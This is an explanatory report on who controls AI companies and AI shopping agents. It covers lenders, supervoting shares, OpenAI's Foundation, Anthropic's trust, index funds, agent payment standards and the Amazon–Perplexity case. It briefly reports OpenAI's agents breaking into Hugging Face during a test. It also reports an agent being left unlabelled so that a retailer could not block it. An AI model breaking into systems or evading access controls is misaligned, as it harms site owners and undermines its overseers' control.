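Lenders get legal rights over the borrower. Many loan contracts contain covenants, which are promises by the borrower, such as to keep a minimum amount of cash or not to borrow more without permission. If the borrower breaks a covenant, the lender can usually demand early repayment or negotiate better terms. Private credit funds write covenants to suit each borrower. Of their loans to AI-related companies, 46 percent are secured, which means that in a default the lender can claim particular assets before other creditors do. Shareholders are paid last.

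Lenders also care about who the borrower's customers are. In August 2026, a subsidiary of the neocloud CoreWeave arranged a $2.6 billion loan to buy equipment for particular customer contracts. The loan lasts about five years but the contracts average only about three, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*. If the subsidiary borrowed the full amount at the start and repaid it in equal yearly instalments, it would still owe about $1 billion when the average contract ended. It would then have to find new business for its ageing chips at market prices.

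Lenders' caution can strengthen the hyperscalers. Van Nieuwerburgh argued in March 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic, which then had no public credit rating, could not have supported financing on this scale alone. They got their computing power through hyperscalers and so were "effectively renting their balance sheet strength". A lab that wants a very large data centre may therefore need a bigger company to sign the lease.

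Anthropic may be growing less dependent on the hyperscalers, because it now has far more cash. Apollo and Blackstone are also financing a $35 billion expansion of its computing capacity, which reduces that dependence but ties Anthropic more closely to Broadcom, which supplies the chips.

Investors who buy shares in AI labs can ask for influence in return. Documented examples include the board seats, consultation rights, revenue targets and computing milestones that cloud companies have obtained. Google's revenue targets directly reward Anthropic for earning more.

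Financiers' influence on what the labs build is harder to show. A company with large debts has good reason to favour products that make money soon, so it might release a model earlier or cut research that has no obvious customer. This is a reasonable inference, but labs would feel some of the same pressure from competitors and their own computing bills. The known terms of the Hyperion and CoreWeave deals cover rent, equipment and repayment, and don't give lenders a say in which models anyone trains.

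### Would a crash make the biggest firms bigger?

Financiers' rights matter most when borrowers can't pay. Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like those of the railways could let the largest AI companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

American railway building peaked at nearly 5 percent of GDP in the early 1870s and then collapsed. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* describes how the industry consolidated after the Panic of 1873, with J. P. Morgan's syndicate reorganising bankrupt lines. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's railway mileage. The consolidation took about thirty years and included more than one bust, so the 1873 crash can't explain all of it.

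For example, a data centre might cost $10 billion, of which $8 billion is debt. If rents collapse and the building and its chips are worth only $5 billion, the owner loses its $2 billion, and the lenders lose $3 billion when they sell the data centre. The buyer gets the same capacity for half the original cost and can undercut anyone who paid the full price.

In a slump, the advantage would go to firms that still have cash, probably including several hyperscalers. Hyperscalers could also make the slump worse for others. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that if demand fell, they might move work from rented data centres into their own, leaving independent landlords with empty buildings to sell. The hyperscalers would be hurt too, because they would still owe rent and guarantees on much of the space they had vacated.

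The telecoms crash of the early 2000s is a more hopeful comparison. Companies had laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed, and when they failed, the surplus made internet capacity cheap. This benefited newer companies, including Google, which bought unused fibre. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, suggests that an AI crash could let utilities and infrastructure funds buy assets cheaply. These owners would have no models of their own to protect, so they might rent the assets to any lab that could pay.

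But fibre stays useful for decades, while faster AI chips replace older ones every two or three years. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, chips and other computing equipment make up about two-thirds of the cost of a large AI campus, so most of what a newcomer could buy cheaply would lose its value quickly. The buildings and power connections would last, and old chips might stay competitive longer if a crash also slowed the development of new ones.

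Newcomers would also have to raise money just after investors had lost a great deal on AI. A start-up that runs an existing open-weight model could get by with a modest amount of cheap computing power, and Princeton CITP suggests that open-weight models could themselves remain useful after a bust. A new frontier lab would need billions of dollars as well as cheap chips. Wheeler's warning is therefore more convincing for frontier labs and data centres than for companies that build products on top of them.

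## Who holds the votes in AI companies?

Founders control the votes at Meta and SpaceX, and Alphabet's founders control the votes there if they agree with each other. A foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust can elect most of Anthropic's. Microsoft is the only one of these six companies where ordinary investors elect the whole board with one vote per share.

The power to replace the person making decisions at an AI company normally belongs to the board of directors, and so to whoever chooses the board. Suppliers and lenders can make a decision very expensive for the company, but they can rarely replace the person making it.

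| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who can dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | All shareholders, with one vote per share | The board |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together | The board |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Elon Musk | Musk, through his supervoting shares |
| Anthropic | A trust chooses four of seven, and the founders' votes decide the rest | The board |
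| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The board |

At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, shareholders vote on the company as a whole. An Alphabet shareholder who likes Google's search business but dislikes Google DeepMind's plans has no separate vote on the lab.

### Supervoting shares

Supervoting shares carry more votes than ordinary shares, and founders usually keep them when a company first sells stock to the public. Suppose a founder owns a fraction *e* of a company, each of the founder's shares has *m* votes and everyone else's has one. Then:

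founder's share of the votes = m·e ÷ (m·e + 1 − e)

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder needs only about 9 percent of the company to have half the votes. Zuckerberg owned about 13.6 percent of Meta in 2025, almost all of it in ten-vote shares, which gave him about 61 percent of the votes.

Page and Brin also hold ten-vote shares. Together they had just over half of Alphabet's votes in 2025, though neither had a majority alone. Alphabet has another class of shares with no votes, so it can pay employees and buy companies with stock without weakening the founders' control.

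Musk has a firmer hold on SpaceX. Before the company's share sale in June 2026, he held 85.1 percent of the votes through 12.3 percent of its ordinary Class A shares and 93.6 percent of its ten-vote Class B shares, according to investingLive (2026). SpaceX's *S-1/A* says that Class B shareholders elect a majority of the board by themselves. Gujarat Samachar's *SpaceX IPO filing says only Elon Musk can remove Elon Musk* (2026) cites a clause, first reported by Reuters, under which only a vote of Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. Most companies with supervoting shares let the board at least try to dismiss the founder, but SpaceX seems to have removed that option, according to Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*.

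SpaceX also bars shareholders with less than 3 percent of its shares from bringing derivative suits, according to Fortune (2026). In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf, for example over gross mismanagement, and any damages go to the company. At the price of the June share sale, a 3 percent stake would have cost more than $50 billion.

Supervoting shares are becoming more common. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. Defenders argue that founders with secure control can invest for the long term, and Ritter's data give them some support. Since 1980,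 technology companies with several share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand extra votes, so the share structure may not explain the difference. Good returns for investors are also weak evidence that a founder is using AI responsibly.

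### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

Public benefit corporation status legally allows directors to turn down profits but doesn't force them to. Their duty to balance shareholders' financial interests with other interests is loosely defined, and in Delaware only shareholders with at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less, can sue to enforce it. Someone harmed by an AI model can't sue to enforce this duty unless they also own enough stock.

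A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation, so the people who choose its directors matter more than the legal label. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had been a public benefit corporation in Nevada but dropped the designation in 2024.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board formally had almost complete control. It was the board of a nonprofit that governed the whole organisation, and Microsoft and the other investors had no vote. On 17 November, four of its six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

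Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The people who forced the reversal had no votes. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, where they could have continued much of their work because Microsoft had chips and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion.

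OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss Altman but couldn't make anyone stay and work for his successor. AI labs are unusually vulnerable to this because much of their value lies in a few hundred people whom competitors are eager to hire.

The directors' formal power still won them concessions from Altman, who initially returned without his board seat and accepted an independent review of the events. That review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). The directors had also given employees very little explanation. If a board dismissed a chief executive for hiding evidence that a model was dangerous, and could show that evidence, more of the staff might take its side. The episode shows that a board can lose, but it is only one case, and the directors handled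 it badly.

### OpenAI after the restructuring

OpenAI restructured in October 2025, after negotiating conditions with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the new public benefit corporation. Delaware News (2025) reports that the Foundation alone can appoint the corporation's directors and can also remove them.

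Shareholders other than the OpenAI Foundation can also remove directors. According to the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of OpenAI's critics, this takes a two-thirds vote, and the shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes match the stakes at the time of the restructuring, these shareholders have 74 percent of the votes and would need nine-tenths of them to remove a director without the Foundation's support. Microsoft, with about 27 percent, could therefore block a removal that the Foundation opposed. The Foundation would also choose the replacement, so investors could use this power to punish a director but not to install their own.

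The Foundation's strongest power is over safety. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Normally, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after hearing from an internal advisory group. But the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds.

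The committee has used this power. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said there had been no pushback. This testimony is better evidence of real control than anything in the restructuring agreements, although OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models were involved or how long the delays lasted.

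The main weakness is that nearly the same people sit on both boards, so the Foundation's directors mostly supervise themselves. The more loyal they feel to the company, the less effective the Foundation's power to dismiss them is. Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board. The restructuring agreements required a second such director within a year, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. He can observe the corporation's board meetings but can't vote there. Two directors who joined in July serve on both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

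Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members work part-time, has its own staff. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, after earlier warning signs. It isn't publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about those signs.

The Foundation also has a financial reason to favour growth, because it will receive additional shares if OpenAI's value increases at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could make the committee less willing to delay a release.

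### Anthropic's trust and founders' share

Anthropic divides control between its founders and an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust has seats for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. It owns one share of Class T stock, which has no economic value but lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors.

Shareholders elect the other three directors, and the founders hold a majority of the shareholder votes. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds one Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Investors who buy ordinary Class A shares split the remaining 49.9 percent, no matter how many shares Anthropic sells.

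The founders' share of the votes could become much larger than their share of the company. According to Lichtenberg's figures, each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, and 846.8 million shares make up about 5 percent of Anthropic, so the seven together own roughly 10 percent. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, which would leave them with about 2 percent of the company and the same 50.1 percent of the votes.

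The founders can lose this control in two ways. The Class F share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it. And if a majority of them can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. Once the Class F share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. Shareholders could then vote on only about a third of the board each year, which would slow a hostile takeover but also protect directors who perform poorly.

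The trust is entitled to four of the seven board seats, but it had filled only three of them in early October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and a director chosen by investors. In a tie, the chief executive had the deciding vote unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust's directors might still have been able to dismiss him, since a vote on his job would presumably count as a conflict, but they couldn't outvote the other directors on ordinary business.

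Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trustees also have no authority over strategy or daily management. They influence Anthropic mainly through the directors they choose. The founders helped select the first trustees, and the trustees choose their own successors. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The four current trustees are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they make a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

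Shareholders may also be able to override the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes an original failsafe that lets a large supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees hold Class E shares, which have votes on a few matters. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to defeat their board, while Anthropic's may be able to do something similar by voting.

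No public dispute has yet tested the trust. In a dispute, it would have some advantages over OpenAI's 2023 board, because Anthropic has far more cash and its investors know about the arrangement in advance. But many employees would probably stay loyal to the founders, and the trust's directors, like OpenAI's board, would have to decide who would run the company the next day.

### The index-fund managers

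Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street are the largest outside shareholders in most big technology companies. They usually cast the votes for the shares their index funds hold, although the returns go to the savers who invest in those funds.

Company filings from 2025 imply the following approximate holdings for the three managers combined:

| Company | Share of voting stock | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
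| Microsoft | 20% | 20% |
| Nvidia | 20% | 20% |
| Amazon | 18% | 18% |
| Alphabet | 20% of Class A | 8% |
| Meta | 20% of Class A | 8% |

Vanguard held about 9 percent of Microsoft, BlackRock between 7 and 8 percent, and State Street about 4 percent. Their similar stakes in Alphabet and Meta give them far fewer votes because the founders' shares carry extra votes. If they owned 20 percent of Anthropic's Class A stock, they would have about 10 percent of the general vote and no say over the trust's four directors.

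A 20 percent stake can decide a close vote at Microsoft because no other shareholder has nearly as much. In 2021, the small hedge fund Engine No. 1 owned about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil but won three seats on its board after the big index managers backed some of its candidates. The managers seldom start such campaigns themselves, and they didn't start this one.

Index fund managers have several reasons to stay passive. They earn a small percentage of the money they manage. If a manager charges 0.05 percent a year and gets companies to make improvements that add $1 billion to the value of its holdings, it earns an extra $500,000 a year, while competing index funds get the same benefit without doing the work. American securities rules also make it easier for investors to hold large stakes if they don't try to control the company. In February 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission's staff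 warned that investors who pressure management could lose this treatment, and BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended their meetings with companies. Vanguard reported that it supported none of the environmental and social shareholder proposals it voted on in the United States during the 2024 season.

BlackRock also raises money for AI infrastructure, including through its agreement with Nvidia. It therefore has business ties with companies whose directors it votes on, which gives it another reason to avoid conflict with them.

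### How common ownership might weaken competition

Even a passive shareholder could affect competition. Suppose the same investors own two rival cloud companies. If one cuts its prices to win customers from the other, the investors gain on one holding and lose on the other. Managers who care about these investors may compete less hard, even if nobody has asked them to.

Economists measure this effect with an extension of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The modified index (MHHI) is the ordinary HHI plus a term for common ownership, called the MHHI delta:

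MHHI delta = Σⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ sⱼ·sₖ·(Σᵢ γᵢⱼ·βᵢₖ) ÷ (Σᵢ γᵢⱼ·βᵢⱼ)

Here *s* is a firm's market share in percent, γᵢⱼ is investor *i*'s share of control over firm *j*, and βᵢₖ is the fraction of firm *k* that investor *i* owns. The theory assumes that firm *j*'s managers maximise the profits of their shareholders' whole portfolios, giving more weight to shareholders with more control. The ratio at the end is how much they value a dollar of profit at firm *k* compared with a dollar at their own firm. It is zero if their shareholders own none of firm *k*.

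Take two firms with 50 percent of the market each, so the HHI is 5,000. One fund owns 20 percent of both. Each firm also has a founder with 20 percent who owns nothing in the other, and thousands of small shareholders have the rest. If every share has one vote and control matches votes, the ratio is:

(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.5

The small shareholders drop out of the calculation because each has a negligible stake. Managers therefore value a dollar of their rival's profit at 50 cents. The MHHI delta is 2 × 50 × 50 × 0.5 = 2,500, and the total rises from 5,000 to 7,500.

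Now give each founder's shares six votes. The founder has 60 percent of the votes and the fund's share falls to 10 percent, although nobody's financial stake has changed. The ratio becomes:

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 0.14

The delta falls to about 714, less than a third of what it was. Even that figure probably overstates the fund's influence. A founder with 60 percent wins every vote, so it would be reasonable to treat the founder as having all the control and the fund none, which would make the delta zero.

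The standard model behind the index assumes that firms choose how much to sell. The average markup, as a share of the price, is then MHHI ÷ 10,000 divided by the elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is 2, the markup is 25 percent with no common ownership, 37.5 percent in the one-vote case and about 28.6 percent when the founders have 60 percent of the votes.

The formula can also produce odd results. If the two founders sold their stakes to thousands of small investors, the fund would be the only large shareholder. The ratio would rise to 1 and the MHHI to 10,000, the same as for a monopoly, although the fund would still own only a fifth of each firm. The calculation gives no weight to the holders of the other 80 percent of the shares, which is hard to justify when they could unite behind a hostile bidder.

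In AI, index funds own suppliers and customers as well as competitors. If Nvidia raises its prices, the funds gain as Nvidia's shareholders and lose as shareholders of Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The MHHI covers one market at a time, so it doesn't count that loss.

### What happened to airline fares

The best-known evidence comes from airlines, which report detailed fare data and often have the same institutional shareholders. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) compared changes in fares with changes in common ownership on US routes from 2001 to 2014. They estimated that tickets on the average route cost 3 to 7 percent more than they would have if the airlines had been separately owned. They also studied BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, which increased common ownership more on some routes than on others, for reasons that had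 little to do with airlines. Fares rose more on the routes that the purchase affected most.

In *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) reanalysed the evidence. They pointed out that the MHHI delta combines ownership with market shares, which can change along with fares for many other reasons, such as a new competitor or a rise in demand. When they separated the components, the correlation with fares came from market shares, not from ownership or control. The result also depended on assumptions about who controlled an airline during bankruptcy, which was common in those years. They found no evidence that common ownership raised fares.

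The reanalysis greatly weakens the original result, and research on another industry supports the same conclusion. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021), in *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry*, found that a model in which each company maximises its own profit explains cereal prices better than one in which companies take account of their shareholders' other holdings.

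Most evidence on common ownership in technology concerns innovation. In *Innovation: The Bright Side of Common Ownership?* (2025), Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz argue that common owners can encourage research when one firm's discoveries help another, because they hold shares in both. Among listed American companies, they found that common ownership was associated with more innovation when firms used similar technologies and less when they sold competing products. AI companies often do both, so the study doesn't give a clear prediction for them.

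Investors in private companies may have more influence. Li, Liu and Taylor (2023), in *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*, studied drug start-ups that shared a venture capital investor. When one start-up made progress, the investor became more likely to hold back a competing project at another. Venture investors often have board seats and decide whether a company gets its next round of money, so they can act on their interests in ways that index funds can't. This could matter for smaller AI developers with the same backers. It matters less for Anthropic, where Microsoft, Google and Nvidia own non-voting shares, though some have contracts that give them other leverage.

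### Which shareholders can discipline which companies

Microsoft's outside shareholders can discipline its leaders if enough of them agree. If holders of 80 percent of the shares vote, the three index managers' 20 percent is a quarter of the votes cast. The managers would still need many other shareholders to join them, and they have little reason to try while the company is doing well. Nvidia and Amazon are in a similar position, although Jeff Bezos still has a large stake in Amazon.

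At Alphabet, founders Page and Brin each have about a quarter of the votes, so outside shareholders need the support of one of them to win a vote. At Meta, outside shareholders would lose even if they were unanimous, because together they have only about 39 percent of the votes.

Shareholders who are outvoted can still sell their shares. Meta's share price fell by about three-quarters between its 2021 peak and November 2022, while Zuckerberg was spending heavily on virtual reality. The investor Brad Gerstner published a letter urging Meta to cut staff and spending, and within weeks the company announced 11,000 job cuts. Zuckerberg didn't have to listen, but a low share price makes it harder to raise money and to pay employees in stock. This pressure may be stronger now that AI companies need so much outside capital. KSL listed a report in October 2026 that Meta was considering a record $95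 billion share sale. But investors who sell because they expect low profits push a company to raise profits, which may or may not make its AI safer.

SpaceX's public shareholders have little more than the same option. At Anthropic, the trust is the only body outside management that can assemble a majority to dismiss the chief executive. Ordinary shareholders have a real say in the other board elections only if the founders are deadlocked.

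OpenAI's Foundation has the broadest formal power of any outside body over a leading lab, but a share sale could complicate it. Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026) reports that the company confidentially filed for one in June 2026 without deciding on the timing. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the Foundation's consent before OpenAI creates new stock that can vote on directors. New investors therefore can't take control away from the Foundation unless it agrees, but most of the people who would decide for the Foundation also sit on the company's board.

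## Who will control the AI agents through which people buy and pay?

It isn't yet clear who will control the AI agents that shop for people. Phone makers, AI labs, retailers and card networks can each block or redirect part of a purchase, and most of them need the others to complete it.

A personal AI agent is a program that acts for its user instead of only answering questions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released one for the general public since mid-2026, according to *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026). If people come to rely on these agents, the companies that run them will have power over sellers as well as users, because a shop can't sell to someone whose agent never considers it.

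### How an agent buys something

Suppose someone asks an agent for waterproof walking boots under $150. The purchase has up to six steps, and different companies have influence at each one:

1. The agent interprets the request. The maker of the phone's operating system or browser can set the default by installing its own agent first. It can also withhold features from rival agents, and an app store can take a cut of their subscriptions.
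2. The agent searches for boots. The AI lab decides which shops and search engines the agent tries first, and could charge shops for inclusion. A retailer can shut the agent out by blocking it.
3. The agent ranks what it finds. The lab sets the ranking rules, so it could sell the top place or leave out a seller that competes with a partner.
4. The agent negotiates, if the seller is open to bargaining. The lab sets the agent's usual bargaining strategy, and the retailer can refuse to bargain with agents. A marketplace that hosts the seller can take a commission on the final price.
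5. The agent identifies itself to the retailer. The authors of the identification standard set the default, and companies that verify agents could charge for the service. The retailer or its security provider can turn away any agent it doesn't recognise.
6. The agent pays. The lab or phone maker can choose the default wallet. The bank, card network and payment processor take fees, and each can decline the payment.

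OpenAI entered payments on 13 November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, which it built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Constantin (2026) describes how it works in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, the user checks the items, the total and the card, then approves the payment with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network issues a payment token, which is a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop receives the real card details.

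OpenAI takes no cut of these purchases for now. The card networks keep a strong position because the wallet can't make payments without their tokens. OpenAI expects users will eventually set spending limits and let the agent buy without asking each time. The ranking step would then matter more, because nobody would check the agent's choice before it paid.

ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), but only American Pro subscribers can use the wallet so far. OpenAI's previous attempt at shopping also suggests that a large audience isn't enough. Instant Checkout started with Etsy sellers in September 2025, and Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025) reported that more than a million Shopify merchants would follow. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that OpenAI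 soon changed course and by March had a redesigned feature for finding and comparing products.

In both attempts, OpenAI worked with established payment companies instead of trying to replace them. PayPal, for example, had agreed to validate card payments for Instant Checkout, according to FStech's *PayPal to bring its wallet and merchant network to ChatGPT in 2026*.

### The competing standards

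Without a common standard, every agent needs a separate connection to every shop. Six agents and 1,000 shops would need 6 × 1,000 = 6,000 connections. If they all used the same standard, each would connect to it once, for a total of 1,006. Several groups of companies are trying to provide that standard, or part of it:

| Standard | What it does | Who governs it | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | Lets shops sell through ChatGPT and other agents | OpenAI and Stripe, a payment processor, developed it and made it open source | Ran Instant Checkout, which OpenAI has moved away from |
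| Universal Commerce Protocol | Covers product search, cart, payment and order tracking | Google leads it as an open standard | 26 sites by September 2026 |
| Agent Payments Protocol | Shows that a user authorised a payment | The FIDO Alliance, after a donation from Google | FIDO is still developing its specifications |
| Verifiable Intent | Lets users authorise and control what an agent buys | Mastercard developed it with Google and contributed it to FIDO | FIDO is still developing its specifications |
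| Visa Intelligent Commerce | Connects agents to Visa's payment network | Visa | Part of Visa's partnership with OpenAI, announced in June 2026 |

The figure of 26 sites, from *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026), is a poor measure of how much people buy through agents. A shop can adopt a standard and sell nothing through it, while ChatGPT Wallet is meant to work with the card systems shops already have. In *Agentic Commerce Is Not The Next Voice Shopping*, Manic (2026) tells merchants that their storefronts are included by default, but still considers shopping through agents unproven.

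The FIDO Alliance is an industry group best known for passkeys, which replace passwords. According to the alliance, people from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments group. People from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair another group, which works on how agents prove who they are, and someone from Amazon is a vice-chair. These companies know the subject well, but they also have a commercial interest in which agents shops accept. Google donated its agentic payments protocol to the alliance and says this will keep the protocol independent of any one platform. Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, points out that the donation also helps Google stay deeply involved in the field.

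An open standard doesn't guarantee a shop access to a popular agent. Google's commerce protocol is open, but American merchants can set up checkout through Google's own merchant service only after Google selects them. Rijo (2026) reports in *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub* that merchants in those two countries have to wait until 2027.

Merchants may have to support several standards for years. PYMNTS predicts in *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) that no single standard will win. Having several standards would reduce the power of any one sponsor, but small shops would probably depend more on companies such as Shopify and Stripe to handle the connections.

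### The argument that agents will become gatekeepers

The best-developed warning comes from the Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, published in November 2026. The institute is an American anti-monopoly advocacy group, so its report argues for intervention and isn't a neutral survey.

Colville, who presented the report's argument in Tech Policy Press, warns that one or a few companies could dominate personal agents. Those companies could then charge merchants excessive commissions and favour sellers that pay them. They could also use what an agent knows about its user to charge each person as much as they will pay, a practice critics call surveillance pricing. The concern extends to politics because people also get news and deal with public services through agents.

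Much of the evidence is about distribution. The institute mapped how five technology giants connect their AI assistants to their other products. It listed 18 products for Microsoft and 29 for Google, including Android, Chrome, Gmail, Maps and Google Pay. Some of these products steer users to the company's own services, some share data with its assistant, and some do both.

The map shows that these companies have an opportunity that a new entrant lacks. It doesn't show how many people use the agents or whether anyone has paid more because of them. The argument is also weaker because Apple controls the iPhone but is still struggling to make Siri work well, as Colville acknowledges, and because OpenAI reached more than a billion people without owning a major operating system. Owning the phone or browser is a large advantage, but it doesn't make up for a poor assistant.

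The warning about commissions is easier to assess with a simple calculation. Suppose a shop makes a profit of *m* on each sale before it pays the agent's fee, and a fraction *r* of the agent's customers would still buy from the shop if it left the agent. If the shop earns the same profit on sales elsewhere, it will stay as long as the fee is no higher than:

m × (1 − r)

Suppose a shop makes $20 on a $100 pair of boots. If 40 percent of an agent's customers would still buy from the shop after it left the agent, the shop will pay up to $12 per sale to stay, but if 90 percent would, it will pay only $2. Even six good agents may not protect shops if each customer uses only one, because each agent would still be the main route to its own customers and could charge shops a high fee. Competition would then help users more than sellers, perhaps because the agents spent the fees on better service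 or lower subscription prices.

Some evidence already suggests that commercial deals affect what AI systems show people. Sine (2026) writes in *Don't Let AI Become the Internet's Gatekeeper* that some licensing agreements between AI companies and news publishers help the publishers appear prominently in answers. Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells web addresses and websites and would lose business if shops no longer needed them.

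Lazar, Kapoor and Kolt (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, made a similar argument before most of these products existed. They warned that agents controlled by platform companies could increase surveillance and make it harder for users to leave. They wanted developers to build agents that represent the user instead.

### Amazon against Perplexity

The main legal fight so far has been over Amazon's attempt to keep out an AI shopping agent. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with a built-in assistant that can shop on Amazon. The assistant works inside the user's own browser and uses the user's Amazon account. It sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions.

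Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that Perplexity's AI products did not have permission to use Amazon's store. Perplexity then declined to give the Comet assistant an identifying label that would have let Amazon recognise and block it, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

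Amazon said the assistant created security and privacy risks and made shopping on its site worse. It also said it has to filter out false advert views from AI traffic before charging advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Perplexity said Amazon sued to stop its customers from using Comet because agents have no eyes to see Amazon's adverts, according to a Reuters report recounted in InternetUA's *Компанія Amazon програла у суді справу про заборону інструментів ШІ* (2026). Both explanations could be true, since an agent that handles accounts badly is a security problem and one that ignores adverts threatens Amazon's income.

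On 9 March 2026, a district court issued a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity's assistant from Amazon while the case continued. The judge found that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if the customer had agreed. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the injunction during the appeal and overturned it on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court held the user was the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win on its hacking claims. The court added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

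Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the district court. The appeals court limited its decision to the evidence before it and set no general rule for AI agents, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*. An agent that runs entirely on its developer's servers might get a different result, because the court relied on how Perplexity's assistant works through the user's browser.

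The ruling doesn't oblige Amazon to let agents in. Constantin reported in November that Amazon still stops agents from buying on its site, that Schwab and JPMorgan also block agents, and that United Airlines will not let them book tickets. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, add eBay. These companies can turn agents away because many customers come to them directly, which means their *r* in the earlier calculation is high. A small shop that few people know by name would find it much harder to refuse agents.

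The industry's work on identifying agents could help retailers. If every agent has to prove its identity, a shop can more easily trust a legitimate agent but also block a rival's.

### How agents could weaken today's platforms

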